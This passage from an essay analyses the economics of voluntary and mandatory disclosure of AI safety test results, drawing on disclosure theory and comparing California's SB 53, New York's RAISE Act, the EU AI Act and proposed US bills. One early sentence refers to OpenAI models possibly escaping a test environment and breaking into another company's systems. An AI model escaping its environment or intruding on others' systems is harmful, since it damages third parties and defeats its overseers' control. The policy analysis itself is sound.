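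Grossman thought a broad disclosure law could even leave buyers worse off. American securities law requires a company that issues shares to disclose every fact that matters to a buyer. If something later goes wrong, buyers can sue and search the company's records for a fact it left out. Companies protect themselves by disclosing so much that the important facts are hard to find. An AI developer that feared such lawsuits might publish 500 pages of test results, and buyers could miss the one worrying result among them.

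He saw a better case for these laws when buyers don't know what to ask. A house can have so many possible defects that it is cheaper for the seller to reveal the known ones than to vouch for every part. Similarly, before the summer of 2026, few outsiders would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its models might escape a test environment and break into another company's systems.

When outsiders know what to ask, a law against lying can achieve much of what a disclosure law would. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, imagine a buyer who asks a silent seller, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires the answer to be truthful, the seller loses the benefit of silence. An AI developer could refuse to answer, but many people would take the refusal as a yes.

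### When cost is the only obstacle

Requiring disclosure by law makes the most sense when sellers stay silent for reasons other than cost. For example, shoppers may not see a missing label on salad dressing as a bad sign, or every firm in an industry may be hiding the same damaging fact. Dranove and Jin report that in many models where voluntary disclosure fails, mandatory disclosure increases competition and benefits consumers, but often lowers firms' profits.

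The case for mandatory disclosure is weaker when sellers stay silent only because proof is expensive. In the earlier example, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a disclosure cost of 0.1, sellers below 0.2 stay silent. Forcing them to disclose would raise average spending on proof from 0.08 to 0.10 per seller. Prices would still average 0.5, and nobody would make better use of any product.

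*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) concludes that sellers in such markets disclose too much even without a law. A seller that pays for proof gets a higher price, but part of that gain comes at the expense of silent sellers, who now look worse. Jovanovic's best policy is to subsidise sales made without disclosure. In the example, a subsidy of 0.4 per silent sale would end disclosure, because a silent seller would then get 0.9, as much as a perfect seller would keep after paying for proof. Jovanovic warns that the conclusion may depend on the assumption that nobody can lie.

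Celik (2013), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, finds two exceptional cases in which sellers disclose too little. In one, some products are so bad that nobody would want them. In the other, buyers think low quality is much more likely than high. In both cases, silence makes products seem so poor that demand falls sharply. If a few AI models were too dangerous for any sensible customer to use, customers might also avoid good models whose developers stayed silent.

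A law could also require disclosure only of bad news, as Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue recommend in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*. Suppose sellers with quality below 0.3 must disclose, again at a cost of 0.1. Silence no longer suggests the worst quality, so fewer good sellers pay to disclose, and the silent sellers are those between 0.3 and 0.5. A fifth of sellers are still silent and total spending is the same, but outsiders can now identify the worst products. Laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents follow the same principle.

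### A duty to publish can discourage testing

In these examples, sellers already know their own quality, but an AI developer may not know whether its model can help with a biological weapon until it pays for a test. In 1985 the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a disclosure law can then backfire by discouraging testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that does fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all.

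Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that nobody knows a model's quality without a test, which costs 0.05. Outsiders can't see whether a developer has run the test. The price the developer receives for the model could also stand for other benefits of seeming safe, such as lighter restrictions.

If the law requires developers to publish every test result and they comply, a developer's silence shows that it hasn't tested, and staying silent earns it 0.5. Testing also earns 0.5 on average but costs 0.05, so no developer tests.

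Now suppose that developers may withhold results, and that outsiders still pay 0.5 for silence at first. A developer can test in secret, publish any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. It gets an average of 0.75 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, which comes to 0.625, or 0.575 after the cost of the test. Developers therefore test, outsiders become suspicious of silence, and unraveling continues until outsiders pay nothing for silence.

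| Rule | Who tests | Value of silence | What a developer keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish any result, but need not test | Nobody | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| May withhold results | Everyone | 0 | 0.45 |
| Must test and publish | Everyone | Silence is illegal | 0.45 |

Developers would prefer the first rule, under which outsiders learn nothing. Under that rule, developers would be indifferent about testing if tests were free, as Matthews and Postlewaite assumed, but would choose not to test if tests cost anything.

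The freedom to withhold results guarantees testing only when tests are cheap. At a cost of 0.2, a developer that nobody expects to test would keep 0.425 by testing and 0.5 by not testing, so it doesn't test. But if outsiders expect every developer to test, a developer gets nothing by staying silent and 0.3 by testing, so everyone tests. Either outcome can last when the cost is between 0.125 and 0.5. Below 0.125, only testing can last. If AI made good safety tests that cheap, sceptical outsiders could get developers to test without any law.

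More testing can be wasteful, as in this example, where the results change what developers earn but not what anyone does. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, also considers information that makes a product more valuable. Suppose a result helps customers use a model better, and the developer can raise its price by the full benefit. If the developer must publish the result, it will test only when the benefit exceeds 0.05, which is exactly when the test is worthwhile, but if it may withhold the result, it will test even when the benefit is zero. Shavell therefore favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. Buyers may need the right to stay silent, since an investor would have little reason to study a struggling AI company if the investor had to share any good news with the owners before making an offer.

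Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that either rule can be better when the cost of testing varies between firms. Suppose that half of developers can test at a cost of 0.05 and the rest can't test at all. If developers may withhold results, the outcome is the same as in the earlier example where half of them held evidence: 21% of all developers hide a bad result, and untested models sell for 0.41 instead of their average value of 0.5. A duty to publish results would prevent both the withholding and the mispricing, but nobody would test.

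Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to test too little if they must publish the results, because a firm usually captures only part of what its information is worth to society. If demand is linear, the firm captures half. A test that cost 0.05 and was worth 0.08 to society would earn the firm only 0.04, so the firm would skip it.

They also find that the choice of rule doesn't matter if firms must compensate customers for all harm, whether or not the firm was careless. Customers then don't need to know the risk, while the firm has its own reason to learn it. If customers can take precautions, the firm even gains by revealing bad news. This result is less reassuring for AI, because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay.

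### Should developers have to test for dangerous skills?

The waste that worried Shavell is small compared with the harm that a test of a dangerous skill might prevent. But the benefit of such a test goes mostly to people who are not the developer's customers, so the developer can't charge for it. A law that made developers publish results without requiring them to test could lead them to cancel these tests.

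Developers often suspect what a test would find, which makes the problem worse. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house and must decide whether to hire a surveyor. Suppose half of developers are hopeful, with quality between 0.5 and 1, and the other half are worried, with quality between 0 and 0.5. Each knows which group it is in.

If developers must publish their test results, hopeful developers test because they expect a result of 0.75 and keep 0.70 after the cost of testing. Outsiders then infer that silent developers are worried and value them at 0.25. Worried developers would keep only 0.20 by testing, so they don't test, and nobody finds out how bad the problem is. If developers could withhold results, the worried ones would test too, hoping for a result above 0.25.

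Bar-Gill and Porat propose a compromise in which sellers must disclose what they know, but only after the sale. This weakens sellers' incentive to test, but by less than ordinary mandatory disclosure does, and the buyer still learns about the problem in time to fix it. A similar rule for AI might require developers to publish their test results three months after a model's release. That could work for flaws that customers can guard against, but it would be too late for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

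A legal duty to test would stop developers from avoiding bad news by not testing, and would make silence a violation. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Similarly, a law that required developers to test a model on 1,000 standard prompts might miss a skill that appears only after further training.

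Letting developers design the tests has a drawback. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that sellers tend to choose pass/fail tests that are too easy. If a test gives a usable result 90% of the time, their reasoning implies that the seller would set a pass mark of about 0.24, which three-quarters of products would meet. That test would remove 37% of outsiders' uncertainty about quality (measured by its variance), while a pass mark of 0.5 would remove 61%. A minimum standard set by a regulator would therefore make results more informative.

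Developers may still find ways around a fixed standard. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that encouraged doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. They also warn that firms may improve the aspects of quality they must disclose and neglect others. A developer that had to publish only the results of a biology test might spend less on preventing cyberattacks.

### The main laws as of December 2026

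The United States has no federal law that requires developers of the most capable models to disclose safety results. Kolt and colleagues describe an order by President Biden that required developers to share the results of adversarial tests with the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main disclosure requirements now come from California, New York and the European Union.

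| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Duty to test | Only what the developer's own safety plan promises | Much as in California | Yes, for models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What the public gets | The safety plan and a report on each new model | Much as in California | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
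| What officials get | Reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The full safety plan, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | The EU's AI Office can test models; the code also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
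| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duties in both state laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's law combines Grossman's two kinds of law by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requiring developers to publish and follow a safety plan. The plan works like an announcement of future tests, which makes a missing result harder to excuse. But developers decide which tests to promise, and results from DeMarzo and colleagues suggest that developers may choose easy ones.

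California lets developers redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that commercial developers value secrecy more than society should, and that organisations have a strategic reason to invoke trade secrets to avoid accountability. Nobody routinely compares the redacted and full versions, so the best check may be the law's protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

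The EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty to test and publish, although much of what it requires goes to officials rather than the public. Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests and appoint independent experts. Meta has refused to sign the voluntary code of practice, but the Act's duties still apply to the company. Those duties concern models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model kept for internal research. California partly fills that gap by requiring developers to summarize risks from internal use.

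Giving information only to officials reduces leakage, but Charnock and colleagues note that it also removes public pressure on a developer to fix the problems an evaluation found. Officials then need the expertise and power to act on the findings themselves.

The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, while New York could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. A developer with a very damaging secret might choose to risk the New York fine rather than disclose, unless it was more afraid of the scandal if it were caught hiding the secret.

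Larger penalties don't always increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies sellers that must pay damages to buyers if they are caught withholding information. When the damages or the chance of getting caught rises, sellers disclose less often. This is probably because buyers pay more for a silent seller's product when they expect compensation. A fine paid to a government doesn't give buyers that reason to pay more.

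### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would go further than the state laws. In December 2026, Transformer, a news site about AI, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, and let the government stop dangerous ones. They would also leave stricter state laws in place.

| Bill | Distinctive terms |
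|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability when a model harms third parties through unintended actions |

Requiring approval before release would strongly discourage silence, since a developer that offered no evidence could not release its model. But developers might prove just enough to win approval, as in the earlier hospital example, unless the regulator specified the evidence it wanted. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent harm from a model while it was being used internally.

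Evaluators inside a company could see some of that internal use, and the company would have less control over what they learned. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would give developers a reason to test even when nobody rewarded them for good results. But most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and developers might replace their current models several times before then.

Dranove and Jin cite the argument that disclosure laws are hard to pass because their benefits are spread among millions of consumers, while a few determined sellers bear the costs. Scandals have sometimes overcome this obstacle. The United States passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906 after exposés of meatpacking and quack medicines, and strengthened its drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

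### Which obstacles would a mandate remove?

A well-enforced law can replace the inferences that unraveling depends on, but it can't create evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

| Obstacle to unraveling | Effect of a mandate |
|---|---|
| Outsiders trust silence too much | Removes it for the facts the law covers, if outsiders read and understand them |
| Developers fear price competition or setting a precedent | Mostly removes it, because every covered developer must disclose |
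| The whole industry shares a damaging secret | Removes it if the law covers the secret and developers have looked for it |
| Investors and regulators reward opposite things | Stops developers from staying ambiguous, but gives them more reason to test weakly or seek redactions |
| Developers may not have run the test | Needs a duty to test; a duty to publish can make it worse |
| Checking is costly and exposes secrets | Remains, and now affects developers that would have stayed silent; private reporting reduces the leakage |
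| Nobody can prove the most a model could do | Remains, though a law can require a minimum effort to find out |
| A developer may have a model it has not declared | Remains, unless officials can inspect its computers or employees report it |

Kolt and colleagues suggest encouraging disclosure without compulsion, by letting developers receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own. This could help with incidents and safeguards, where each developer can learn from the others' mistakes. It would be less useful for capabilities, because the leading developer would have the most to reveal and the least to learn.

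A mandate also has limited reach abroad. The EU can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, but it can't compel a foreign government to reveal a military model.
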